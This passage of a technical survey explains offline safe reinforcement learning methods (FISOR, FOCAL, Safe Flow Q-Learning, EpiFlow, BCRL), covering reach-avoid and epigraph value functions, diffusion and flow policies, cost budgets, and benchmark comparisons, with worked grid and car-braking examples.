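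Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use the same split for an agent that learns by interaction. Their reward values are those of the current policy, which avoids actions it classifies as unsafe, so an agent stuck at the start would learn that waiting earns nothing. They present the split as a target for each policy update, not as an exact decomposition of the whole control problem. Using the current policy's values offline would again require evaluating actions missing from the log. Keswani and colleagues avoid that requirement but train their reward values on all logged transitions, so their method overvalues waiting, as FISOR does.

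Excluding unsafe transitions makes the reward values depend on the safety classifier. If the classifier wrongly rejects cell B, the detour is excluded and every safe action at the start has a value of zero. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a similar problem explains the very low returns of CPQ, which updates its values only on state-action pairs it classifies as safe. CPQ also treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, so its results do not show how much the exclusion alone lowers returns.

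### Putting the goal and the safety rule into one value

A robot can usually stay safe by resting forever, as Hsu and colleagues note. *Reach-avoid* learning rules this out by making arrival part of the requirement. Let l(s) be at most zero in the target and positive elsewhere. A trajectory then has the value

min over t of max{l(s_t), worst h up to time t},

which is at most zero exactly when the system reaches the target without an earlier violation. The best achievable value obeys

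V(s) = max{h(s), min{l(s), min over a of V(s′)}}.

A successful state must satisfy the rule and either lie in the target or have an action that leads to another successful state. Learning separately which states can reach the target and which can stay safe, then intersecting the two sets, gives wrong answers. The intersection includes states from which a controller can do either but not both, and it leaves out states from which the controller can reach the target before an unavoidable violation.

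In the grid, this recursion alone would not end the waiting, because an agent that waits can still arrive later. Discounting breaks the tie:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · max{l(s), h(s)} + γ · max{h(s), min{l(s), min over a of V(s′)}}.

Suppose l is −1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere, and h is 1 in the hazard and −1 elsewhere. A cell k safe moves from the goal then has the value 1 − 2γ^k. At γ = 0.9, moving up from the start gives −0.31 and waiting gives −0.18, so the agent moves up.

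Discounting made the safety value understate distant dangers, but it makes the reach-avoid value reject some states from which the agent could safely reach a distant goal. With these numbers, a cell more than six moves from the goal counts as a failure, and at γ = 0.99 the limit rises to 68 moves. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set always lies within the true set and approaches it as γ goes to 1.

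Reach-avoid values ignore whatever happens after arrival. If the target is to get within 10 m of the wall, the car at 20 m and 10 m/s succeeds and then crashes. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, solve this by computing the safety value first and replacing l(s) with

max{l(s), V_h*(s)}.

Reaching the target now counts only if the state is feasible. Sharpless and colleagues prove that this gives the right value for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. The policy may need memory, however, because a minor hazard may be worth crossing before a robot has reached its target but not afterwards. They therefore add the best target score and the worst violation so far to the state, and prove that adding more history cannot improve the policy.

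Their algorithm ranked first or second on every task in a comparison with ten other algorithms. When they added noise to the dynamics of a running robot, it still did best on the reach-and-stay-safe task at levels up to moderate. At the highest level, all methods did equally badly. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends the approach to problems with an adversary and applies it to drug dosing.

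A reach-avoid value also doesn't distinguish low-cost routes from high-cost ones. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) introduces RC-PPO, which minimizes total cost subject to reaching the goal and avoiding unsafe states. Earlier methods combined these objectives into a weighted sum, which does not minimize that cost directly. RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as those methods and reduced the total cost by up to 57 percent.

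When the dynamics are random, the aim is to succeed with high probability. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that an ordinary sum of rewards can represent this probability exactly. For instance, if an episode ends at the target or at a violation, and the only reward is 1 for entering the target, the average total reward equals the probability of success. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that maximizing this probability while capping the chance of a violation can require a policy that depends on more than the current state. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cost to minimize. Its method learns the states from which a probabilistic reach-avoid requirement can be met, and the paper reports lower costs in simulation.

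The experiments of Hsu, Sharpless and So trained agents by interaction, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on a fixed log. The recursions could still be used offline if a learner replaced the minimum over actions with FISOR's asymmetric regression and computed the memory variables of Sharpless and colleagues from each recorded trajectory. The training procedure of Sharpless and colleagues could not be used offline, because it repeatedly starts new runs from states the agent has just visited. The log would also need transitions that connect the start to the target safely, though not necessarily within one trajectory. Many DSRL tasks do not fit this format because they involve running or circling quickly and have no target to reach.

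### Why infeasible states need a goal

A deployed controller needs to recover from infeasible states because some episodes start in them, and errors or disturbances push it into others. In Safety-Gymnasium, the episode continues after the robot enters a hazard, so every further step inside adds to the cost.

Zheng and colleagues removed the recovery goal by giving infeasible states zero weight when they trained the policy. The table compares the normalized costs with those of plain imitation of the whole log:

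| Task | FISOR | No recovery goal | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 6.19 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 4.47 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.97 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 3.89 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 1.54 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 3.30 |

Without recovery, the average cost on CarButton2 rose from about 6 to about 65 per episode, and on half the tasks the policy was less safe than plain imitation. Giving infeasible states zero weight removes all their training examples, so the network has to extrapolate there. The experiment shows that the policy needs some training in infeasible states. It does not show how much of the benefit comes from minimizing V_h, which would require a comparison with a policy that imitates the log in those states.

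V_h may not always give useful guidance. Once the robot is inside a hazard, h is 25 under FISOR's labels and no future value can be higher. Q_h is then 25 for every action, whether the robot leaves or stays, so the recovery goal amounts to imitating the log. Before a violation, V_h still gives some guidance, because discounting makes a later violation score better than an earlier one. A summed cost V_c would favor leaving the hazard quickly. Zheng and colleagues use V_c for infeasible states in their first formulation and then replace it with V_h.

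Li and colleagues stress that even a well-chosen recovery goal does not guarantee safety. It favors actions with a smaller predicted violation, but no policy can avoid violating the constraint from an infeasible state.

### When the learned boundary is wrong

When V_h is near zero, a small error can switch the policy from one goal to the other. If the car is moving at 10 m/s, 26 m from the wall, V_h is −1. An estimate of +0.5 would make it brake fully, although it still has a meter to spare. Once the estimate drops below zero, the car pursues reward again, so it may alternate between braking and coasting, which is safe but wastes time. In the grid, the same error in cell B could make the agent turn back each time it got there, even with correct reward values.

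Mistaking an infeasible state for a feasible one is more dangerous, but the check on actions limits the harm. Suppose the learned Q_h is never off by more than 1 m. Any action it approves then has a true Q_h of at most 1, so the car will be at most 1 m short of its stopping distance. If it brakes fully from then on, it will hit the wall at no more than 2 m/s. This bound depends on a graded h. With labels of −1 and 25, the size of the error does not indicate how severe the crash would be.

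V_h and Q_h can also disagree, since they are separate networks. If V_h is negative but Q_h is positive for every action, FISOR's feasible-state rule excludes them all. Conversely, in the state from the earlier calculation, V_h is positive because 30 percent of the logged actions are dangerous, even though the other 70 percent are safe. FISOR's recovery goal then favors the safe actions, so wrongly labeling the state infeasible reduces return somewhat but safety only a little.

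Keswani and colleagues handle the same state differently, training the policy on a transition only if V_h and Q_h have the same sign. Their method would discard the 70 percent of actions that are safe and keep the dangerous ones as examples to reconstruct, relying on the slope of Q_h to push the policy away from them. Such states may well lie in narrow passages, where the policy most needs examples of safe actions.

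## Turning the learned values into a policy

The trained values Q_r and Q_h give scores for any action in any state, but a controller still needs a way to generate candidate actions. Searching all possible actions for the best score would tend to select actions whose scores are wrong, so offline methods train a generator on the logged actions and use the values to steer it.

### Reweighting the logged actions

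In a feasible state, FISOR maximizes the average reward advantage A_r over actions with Q_h ≤ 0 while keeping the policy π close to the behavior policy π_β. Zheng and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_β) over the policy's own actions. If each unit of divergence costs μ, the policy maximizes the sum over safe actions of

π(a|s) · [A_r(s, a) − μ · log(π(a|s) / π_β(a|s))].

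At the maximum, moving a little probability from one safe action to another cannot help, so A_r − μ · log(π/π_β) must be the same for all of them. Solving for π gives π_β · exp(A_r/μ), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same argument works in infeasible states, with −A_h in place of A_r and no restriction on the actions. With α₁ and α₂ for the two values of 1/μ, the result is

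π*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · w(s, a),

where the weight w(s, a) is

- exp(α₁ · A_r(s, a)) in a feasible state if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0,
- 0 in a feasible state if Q_h(s, a) > 0,
- exp(−α₂ · A_h(s, a)) in an infeasible state.

(The published proof has the sign of the KL terms reversed, but the result is correct.)

Suppose the log contains three speeds for passing a hazard, all equally often, and α₁ = 3 as in FISOR:

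| Action | A_r | Q_h | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Medium | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Fast | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Without the safety condition, the fast action would have a probability of 0.70. Exact advantages are never positive, but learned ones can be. Positive values do no harm within a state, because adding a constant to all three advantages multiplies every weight by the same factor.

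In infeasible states, FISOR uses α₂ = 5. For the car at 20 m and 10 m/s, Q_h is +5 for a second of full braking and +9.75 for a second of braking at 1 m/s². The gentler action's weight relative to full braking is exp(−5 · 4.75), or about 5 in 100 billion, so the policy almost always brakes fully. If h were in kilometers instead of meters, the relative weight would be 0.98 and the policy would merely imitate the log. The right α₂ therefore depends on the units of h.

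With α₁ and α₂ fixed, the weighted formula also has a solution as long as some supported action is safe. A fixed limit on the divergence doesn't guarantee this. If only 1 percent of the logged actions in a state are safe, every safe policy has a divergence of at least log(100), or about 4.6, so a limit below that leaves no solution.

The learner can use *weighted behavior cloning*, which imitates the logged actions and weights each one by w. The learner does not need a model of π_β, because the logged actions were sampled from π_β.

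### Why one peak is not enough

Imitation can still fail if the policy is too simple for the data. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and the log contains equally many swerves to the left (−1) and to the right (+1). Steering between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. A Gaussian policy, which has a single peak, fits these data best with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It steers into the obstacle 38 percent of the time, although every action in its training data was safe. Li and colleagues point out in *Safe Score Matching* that the safe actions in a state may form several separate groups, and that a policy with one peak cannot cover them without also covering the unsafe actions between them.

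A diffusion model can represent several peaks. During training, the learner takes a logged action a, adds random noise z to get

a_t = α_t · a + σ_t · z,

and trains a network z_θ to predict z from the noisy action, the state and the noise level t. (The factors α_t and σ_t set the mix of action and noise, and α_t has nothing to do with α₁ and α₂.) To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in several steps, five in FISOR. Noise that starts slightly to the right usually ends up at the right swerve, and likewise on the left.

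FISOR changes only the loss, which becomes the average over the log of

w(s, a) · ‖z − z_θ(a_t, s, t)‖².

An action appears in the log in proportion to π_β, so it contributes to this loss in proportion to π_β · w, which within each state equals π* times a constant. The weighted loss is therefore the ordinary diffusion loss for a log recorded by π*. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the model generates actions from π*.

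The usual alternative is to train the diffusion model on the unweighted log and steer it during generation with a second network. This network has to score partly denoised actions at every noise level, which Q_r and Q_h cannot do because they were trained only on clean actions. Zheng and colleagues avoid this approach because such networks are hard to train, but changing α₁ or α₂ in FISOR then requires retraining the policy.

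The constant differs between states, which matters when the network's fit is imperfect. A state in which few logged actions are safe has a small total weight, so fitting it poorly adds little to the training loss.

Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's diffusion model with a Gaussian policy on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The Gaussian version exceeded the cost limit on five, while FISOR met it on all six. On CarPush2, the normalized cost was 4.45 with the Gaussian, 0.89 with diffusion and 3.89 for plain imitation of the whole log, so the Gaussian was less safe than plain imitation even with good weights. The comparison covers only cost, so it does not show whether the Gaussian earned more reward. Li and colleagues found that diffusion also helped an agent that learns by interaction under a cost budget. On CarGoal1, a diffusion policy had a higher reward and a lower cost than a Gaussian one.

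### What FISOR adds at deployment

At each step, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Q_h. If each candidate independently had a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, all 16 would be unsafe less than once in 100 billion steps. The real benefit is smaller because the same errors in Q_h affect both the training weights and the choice among candidates.

This rule also overrides much of the reward weighting. In the example above, the policy generates the medium speed 71 percent of the time. But the slow action has a lower Q_h, and there is a 99.6 percent chance that at least one of 16 candidates is slow, so the controller almost always goes slowly. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of candidates on CarPush1, more candidates made the policy more conservative but had little effect on whether it met the cost limit. The selection rule may therefore explain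 some of FISOR's low returns.

FISOR also caps the training weights, at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones, so that a few transitions with extreme advantages cannot dominate training. In infeasible states, the cap applies to any action whose Q_h is more than about 1 below V_h. All such actions get the same weight, even if some are safer than others, so the safer ones have to be picked out in the choice among the 16 candidates.

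### Following the slope of the values

*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) lists three ways besides weighting to use learned values with diffusion models and the related flow models: training the generator to match the slope of the value with respect to the action, using policy-gradient methods that need fresh data from the current policy, and differentiating the value through the generator. Offline methods cannot collect fresh data, and differentiating through many generation steps takes a lot of computation. Several recent offline methods therefore use a generator that needs only one step.

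Keswani and colleagues do this in FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning). The generator is a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a logged action into a code of 32 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so at deployment the controller can draw a random code and decode it into an action in one pass.

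For a logged action a and its reconstruction â, the main part of the loss is

‖a − â‖² − λ_r · Q_r(s, â) in feasible states,

‖a − â‖² + λ_h · Q_h(s, â) in infeasible states.

The first term keeps the output close to the log, while the second shifts it in the direction that improves the value. Because each transition uses either Q_r or Q_h, FOCAL needs no price for trading reward against safety within a transition. It skips a transition whenever V_h and Q_h have different signs:

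| V_h(s) | Q_h(s, a) | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | weight exp(α₁ · A_r) | imitates, shifts toward higher Q_r |
| ≤ 0 | > 0 | weight 0 | skips |
| > 0 | > 0 | weight exp(−α₂ · A_h) | imitates, shifts toward lower Q_h |
| > 0 | ≤ 0 | weight exp(−α₂ · A_h), up to 150 | skips |

The shift can turn a safe logged action into an unsafe one. At 30 m and 10 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² for the next second has a Q_h of −0.25. If Q_r falls by 0.5 for each extra m/s² of braking and λ_r = 0.4, the loss is lowest at 1 − (0.4/2) · 0.5 = 0.9 m/s², where Q_h is +0.25. Keswani and colleagues prove that the shift is at most λ_r/2 times the steepest slope of Q_r, but this bound does not keep Q_h below zero. FISOR's weights do not shift the training examples.

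### How errors in the values reach the policy

Keswani and colleagues justify the slope by comparing how the two kinds of training respond to errors. Suppose a learned advantage has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its weight exp(α₁ · A_r) is then too large by an average factor of exp(α₁²σ²/2), and its standard deviation, relative to the correct weight, is

exp(α₁²σ²/2) · √(exp(α₁²σ²) − 1).

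With α₁ = 3, this is about 9 for σ = 0.5 and about 8,100 for σ = 1, so doubling the error makes the weight about 900 times noisier. For FOCAL, the variance of the update has a proven bound proportional to the variance of the error, so doubling σ only doubles the bound on the update's standard deviation.

The comparison overstates the problem for FISOR. The exponential formula assumes uncapped weights, but FISOR caps them, which limits the noise but adds some bias. The formula also includes errors shared by every action in a state, which scale all the weights there equally and leave the policy unchanged.

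Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's slope terms with capped exponential weights on AntVelocity and DroneCircle and left everything else the same. The cost then varied more during training and rose above the limit several times, while the original version's cost stayed below it. But FISOR, which combines the same kind of weights with a diffusion model, had a final cost of 0.00 on both tasks. Exponential weights may therefore cause problems mainly with certain generators or training schedules.

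Following slopes does not guarantee a stable method either. Zheng and colleagues adapted the reachability method of Yu and colleagues to offline data by adding an imitation term and following the slopes of both Q_r and Q_h, with a learned multiplier for safety. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, this version averaged a normalized cost of 17.13 and a return of −0.08, compared with a cost of 0.17 and a return of 0.54 for FOCAL. Among other differences, FOCAL trains its values independently of the policy and has no multiplier to adjust.

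### FOCAL's choice among candidates

Like FISOR, FOCAL generates 16 candidates per step, but it executes the one with the highest Q_r among those with Q_h ≤ 0. If none passes, it executes the one with the lowest Q_h. In the example with three speeds, FOCAL's rule picks the medium speed, while FISOR's picks the slow one. FOCAL's rule gives up less reward but leaves a smaller margin for errors in Q_h. On Hopper, going from one candidate to 16 raised the return from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered the cost from 0.40 to zero.

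FOCAL also varies how widely it samples, drawing the random codes with a standard deviation of −V_h(s), limited to between 0.1 and 1. The candidates are therefore diverse far from danger and cluster around the most typical action near the boundary of the feasible region. The implementation then clips each of the 32 numbers in a code at ±0.5, so when the standard deviation is 1, about 62 percent of them land exactly on a limit.

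This adaptive width had a cost of 0.80 on CarGoal1, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed widths, and 0.58 on DroneRun, compared with 0.80 to 1.33. On two other tasks, no setting had any cost. The narrowest fixed width had the highest cost on DroneRun, so narrow sampling is not safer in itself. A plausible explanation is that near the boundary, the most typical action in the log may be dangerous, and the controller may need a rare evasive action instead.

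Generating actions in one pass saves time. Keswani and colleagues measured 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, including the simulation itself. At 18 milliseconds per step, FISOR would be barely fast enough for a controller that runs 50 times per second and too slow for one that runs 100 times. The gap is larger than FISOR's five denoising steps would suggest, so differences between the two programs probably account for part of it.

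### Distilling a flow model into one step

*Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) obtains a one-step policy differently. It first trains a *flow model* to imitate the logged actions. Like a diffusion model, a flow model turns noise into an action over several steps, but it follows a learned velocity field and adds no further randomness, so the same state and starting noise always give the same action. A second network, the actor, then learns to reproduce the flow model's output in a single pass, a process called *distillation*.

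The actor also learns to improve the values. Its objective depends on whether the state is feasible, and a penalty keeps the actor close to the flow model. The gradient of the value passes through the actor only once. The idea comes from *Flow Q-Learning*, which has no safety constraints and performed well on 73 offline tasks. Tayal and colleagues add the safety value and a calibration step that uses held-out data to adjust the safety threshold.

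Safe Flow Q-Learning takes somewhat longer to train than diffusion-based methods but selects actions much faster. On a boat navigation task and the Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks, it matched or exceeded the performance of earlier methods with fewer violations. It does not choose among candidate actions at deployment, which saves time but removes a check that could catch the actor's mistakes.

Generating an action in a single pass works less well when the data have several peaks. In *Q-Flow*, Doo lists limited expressivity as the drawback of one-step distillation, based on tests with two-dimensional synthetic data. In the example of the two swerves, the actor's output changes continuously with its random input, so if some inputs lead to the left swerve and others to the right, some inputs in between must lead into the obstacle. The same is true of a CVAE decoder and even of a diffusion model,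 but a generator with more steps can switch more sharply between the swerves, so that fewer inputs lead into the obstacle.

### Constraining the code instead of the action

FOCAL's program builds on that of an earlier method, LSPC (latent safety-constrained policy), which Koirala, Jiang, Sarkar and Fleming published in 2025. LSPC also uses a CVAE. It first learns a set of codes that decode into safe actions, then trains the policy to earn reward within that set, using exponential weights. Keswani and colleagues compared it with FISOR and FOCAL on 26 DSRL tasks, at the limits Zheng and colleagues used:

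| Method | Safety-Gymnasium return, cost | Bullet return, cost | MetaDrive return, cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0 |
| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 | 0 |
| LSPC | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 | 11 |

LSPC had the highest returns on MetaDrive but exceeded the cost limit on six of the nine tasks there. FOCAL had clearly higher returns than FISOR in the first two simulators. On MetaDrive, FOCAL's return was about the same as FISOR's but its cost was almost three times as high, and on one task its cost averaged 4.7 per episode against a limit of 5. The comparison also leaves out the two CarPush tasks, where FISOR's diffusion model made a large difference.

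### Which method suits which data

A diffusion policy is safer when operators in the log handled the same situation in clearly different ways and an action between theirs would be dangerous. If there is usually one sensible action, or if the controller has only a few milliseconds per decision, a one-step policy performs almost as well and responds much faster.

Errors in the learned values also affect the policy. FISOR's training uses the values only at logged actions, where they are most reliable, but the exponential magnifies their errors. FOCAL and Safe Flow Q-Learning need the values to have the correct slope around the logged actions. This slope is harder to learn from labels of −1 and 25 than from a graded h, because binary labels can make Q_h flat over a wide range of actions and then jump where actions stop being safe.

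Exponential weights also work better when safe actions are so rare that V_h wrongly marks a state as infeasible. Suppose 99 percent of the logged actions in a state lead to an immediate violation and 1 percent are completely safe. With FISOR's labels and τ = 0.9, the safe actions still get the maximum weight of 150 and the dangerous ones get about 0.00002, so a policy that fits these weights almost always acts safely. FOCAL skips the safe actions in this state.

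### When the log contains no safe action

None of these methods reliably finds a safe action that is missing from the log. In FISOR, this follows from the formula, which makes π* zero wherever π_β is zero. Suppose the car is 26 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the log comes from drivers who never braked harder than 1 m/s². Full braking would stop the car 1 m before the wall. But FISOR's candidates would all brake at about 1 m/s² or less, whether it drew 16 of them or 1,000. Even the best candidate, repeated at every step, would take the car into the wall at 6.9 m/s.

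FOCAL and Safe Flow Q-Learning can choose actions slightly outside the logged data by following the slope of Q_h. In this example, the slope correctly points toward harder braking, but the car needs at least 1.92 m/s² and the imitation term keeps the policy near 1 m/s². Weakening that term would allow harder braking here, but elsewhere it would let the policy follow slopes that no data support.

Even where the log contains safe actions, the training conditions apply only in logged states. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason FISOR still violates constraints, because the proof that safe actions keep the system safe also requires the log to cover the states that the new policy visits.

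## Adding a return target or a remaining cost budget to the state

FISOR and similar methods learn reward and safety separately, then combine them with a rule in each state. In the six-cell grid, this left the agent waiting at the start forever, because its reward values assumed that it would cross the hazard on the next step. The alternative is to add one number to the state and check whether both goals are feasible together. This number is the return the controller still has to earn in the epigraph method, and the cost it may still incur in budget-conditioned reachability.

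### The largest return a safe policy can earn

Pick a target z and ask whether some policy can earn a return of at least z without ever breaking the rule. The best safe return from a state is the largest z for which the answer is yes. After a step with reward r, the rest of the trajectory must satisfy r + γ · (later return) ≥ z, so the new target is

z′ = (z − r)/γ.

A step without reward raises the target by a factor of 1/γ, which makes waiting expensive. In the grid, where the goal pays 10 and γ is 0.9, the largest achievable target at the start is 7.29, the return of the detour. With that target, the agent has these options:

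| Action at the start | New target | Best safe return from the next cell | Achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into the hazard | 8.1 | none | no |
| Wait | 8.1 | 7.29 | no |
| Up, to begin the detour | 8.1 | 8.1 | yes |

The agent has to take the detour. Its target rises to 9 and then 10 along the way, and the reward at the goal meets it exactly. With a target of 6, the agent could have waited once but not twice.

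Control theorists developed this idea for problems in which the state must stay inside a fixed set. Halil Mete Soner's work on these problems in the 1980s assumed strict conditions on how well the controller can steer the system. In 2013, Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani avoided those conditions by computing the *epigraph* of the best achievable cost, which is the set of all pairs of a state and a number at or above the best cost from that state. They solved the resulting equation numerically for a system with two state variables.

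So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to larger systems. Their controllers must settle in a target region without entering an unsafe one, and z is an upper limit on the total cost of being outside the target. They train one policy for many values of z in a simulator, use bisection to find the smallest achievable z for each sampled state, and fit a network to the results. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, z does not scale the gradients, so a large value does not destabilize training.

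They tested the method on a simulated F16 with 17 state variables, which had to settle at low altitude inside a narrow flight corridor. From random starts, some of which may have made success impossible, the aircraft stayed safe in 82 percent of runs and settled in 84 percent. A Lagrangian method was equally safe but settled in only 1 percent. Fixing z at 1.8 for every state raised safety to 86 percent, but only 2 percent of runs settled. Fixing z at 0 gave 79 percent safety and the same 84 percent settling rate, so choosing z separately for each state added only about 3 percentage points of safety.

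### The offline version, EpiFlow

So and Fan named offline learning as future work, and Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, took it up. They measure safety by a margin ℓ = −h, which is negative in unsafe states, and define

V̂(s, z) = max over policies of min{return − z, lowest discounted margin γ^t · ℓ(s_t)}.

This is at least zero exactly when a safe policy can earn z. It obeys the recursion

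V̂(s, z) = min{ℓ(s), γ · max over a of V̂(s′, z′)}.

The log contains no values of z, so the learner draws one at random for each logged transition and computes z′ from the recorded reward. Expectile regression then approximates the maximum over logged actions, as in FISOR.

However, the recursion alone is not enough. Let V_s(s) be the best achievable lowest margin, ignoring reward. It satisfies

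V_s(s) = min{ℓ(s), γ · max over a of V_s(s′)},

which is the same equation without z. A network that ignores z and always returns V_s therefore has zero error on every transition. It would accept a target of 1,000 at the start of the grid, because no step of the recursion compares the target with the return actually earned. So and Fan's definition makes that comparison at the end of the trajectory. When Tayal and colleagues trained on the recursion alone, their plots of V̂ looked nearly the same for every z.

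Their remedy is an upper bound. A policy that must be both safe and profitable cannot beat the best policy for either goal alone, so

V̂(s, z) ≤ min{V_r(s) − z, V_s(s)},

where V_r is the best return ignoring safety. EpiFlow learns V_r and V_s separately and adds a penalty whenever V̂ exceeds the bound.

The bound leads to the right answer even though V_r includes unsafe shortcuts. At the start of the grid, V_r is 9, so the bound permits a target of 8. Going up raises the target to 8.89 in a cell where V_r is only 8.1, so the bound makes V̂ negative there, and the recursion carries this back to the start. Waiting twice raises the target to 9.88, above even the unsafe return of 9. Every option fails, so the learner correctly rejects 8.

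The penalty's weight has to be tuned. On a boat navigation task, a weight of 0.1 still left some targets far too high, while larger weights made V̂ follow the recursion less closely. Tayal and colleagues chose 0.25 after comparing the reward and cost of the resulting policies, which requires running them.

During training, EpiFlow finds the largest feasible target z*(s) by bisection and trains a one-step actor to choose actions that keep V̂ high at that target. It also keeps the actor close to a flow model of the logged actions, as in Safe Flow Q-Learning. The actor does not take z as an input, so the deployed controller does not have to track it. If no target is feasible, EpiFlow sets z* to its lowest allowed value and trains the actor to recover safety.

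### What happens when the target is too high

If z* is too high, no safe policy can reach it, and V̂ then trades off the missing return against the size of the violation. Suppose the hazard has ℓ = −1 and the learner overestimates the target at the start as 8.5. The detour falls 1.21 short of this target, so it scores −1.21. Waiting one step and then crossing the hazard scores −0.81, because discounting shrinks the violation. The agent therefore waits, and if it finds the same target at the next step, it waits again. If the hazard had ℓ = −25, the detour would still be best.

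EpiFlow's benchmarks label safe states 25 and unsafe states −1, so even a modest loss of return can outweigh a violation. Discounting also shrinks distant violations, so with γ = 0.99, a violation 200 steps ahead counts as only −0.13. Tayal and colleagues attribute EpiFlow's remaining violations to slightly optimistic targets where the log has little data near the safety boundary.

### EpiFlow's results

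Tayal and colleagues evaluated each method from 500 safe starting states with five training seeds. They also combined FISOR's safety value with EpiFlow's flow-based actor, to separate the effect of the new value from that of the new policy. The table averages their results over the boat task and eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 10:

| Method | Normalized return | Normalized cost |
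|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| FISOR's value with EpiFlow's actor | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| EpiFlow | 0.32 | 0.03 |

About two thirds of the gain in return comes from the epigraph value function. Policy extraction also matters a great deal. On the boat task, weighted behavior cloning with the same value function had an average cost of 18.6 per episode, while the flow-based actor had zero cost.

EpiFlow improved most over FISOR on the velocity tasks HalfCheetah and Ant, where its return was 0.16 higher. On CarGoal1, where a car must reach goals among hazards, all three methods had a return of 0.02. On CarButton1, EpiFlow raised the return from FISOR's −0.27 to only −0.14. An exact epigraph value would rule out endless waiting, so either waiting is not the main reason for these low returns or the learned targets are too inaccurate to prevent it.

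On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, EpiFlow had no observed violations and the highest return of any method without violations. C2IQL, which works with a cost budget, had a higher return than EpiFlow on three of the four running tasks, including 0.67 against 0.33 on AntRun. Its normalized cost on those three tasks was about 0.1, or about one violation per episode, so C2IQL is the better choice under a budget of 10 but unacceptable under a hard constraint. It also exceeded the limit on most of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, by a factor of 25 on HalfCheetah.

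### Carrying the remaining cost budget

When some violations are tolerable, the number added to the state can be a cost budget δ. Let Q_c*(s, a) be the lowest expected discounted cost after taking action a in state s, and let V_c*(s) be its minimum over actions. *Beyond Hard Constraints*, by Brahmanage and Kumar, calls a pair (s, δ) feasible if V_c*(s) ≤ δ and allows an action if Q_c*(s, a) ≤ δ. Every feasible pair therefore allows at least the lowest-cost action.

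With deterministic dynamics, the budget changes just as the return target does:

δ′ = (δ − c)/γ.

The paper proves that a deterministic policy meets the cost limit if and only if it takes only allowed actions. The controller can then maximize reward over those actions without a Lagrange multiplier.

With a budget of zero, the method enforces a hard constraint, because only states with V_c* = 0 are feasible and the budget never grows. Learned cost values are unreliable for checking whether V_c* = 0, so FISOR uses V_h instead. The published experiments use cost limits of at least 10.

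### Budgets when outcomes are random

Subtracting the recorded cost from the budget can let the average cost exceed the budget if outcomes are random. Suppose an action costs nothing now but leads with probability 0.1 to a bad state where a cost of 10 is unavoidable, and otherwise to a good state where the controller can avoid all cost. Ignoring discounting, Q_c* is 1, so a budget of 1 allows the action. In the good state, the controller still has its full budget and may incur a cost of 1. If it does, the average cost is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 10 = 1.9, almost twice the budget.

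Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, therefore has a second version with a different update:

δ′ = V_c*(s′) + (δ − Q_c*(s, a))/γ.

In the example, the new budget is 0 in the good state and 10 in the bad one, which averages to 1. The update deducts only avoidable cost, the amount by which the controller's action is worse than the safest one. Bad luck raises the budget by as much as it raises the unavoidable cost.

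Any policy that takes only actions allowed under this update meets the limit on expected cost, provided the limit is at least the average unavoidable cost over starting states. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit, as 10 percent do in the example. The rule may also exclude some policies that would have met the limit. With deterministic transitions, this update reduces to the simpler one.

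### Training for every budget at once

BCRL first learns Q_c* and V_c* from the log, ignoring reward. For each transition, it then draws a random δ between Q_c*(s, a) and a maximum, computes δ′, and trains reward values on the extended states. An action therefore appears in training only with budgets of at least Q_c*(s, a). In the grid, if entering the hazard has a cost of 1, a budget of zero never covers it, so the reward values for that budget come only from safe routes and waiting does not look better than the detour. Because later costs are discounted, a budget of 0.95 grows to 1.06 after one wait, which is enough to cross the hazard.

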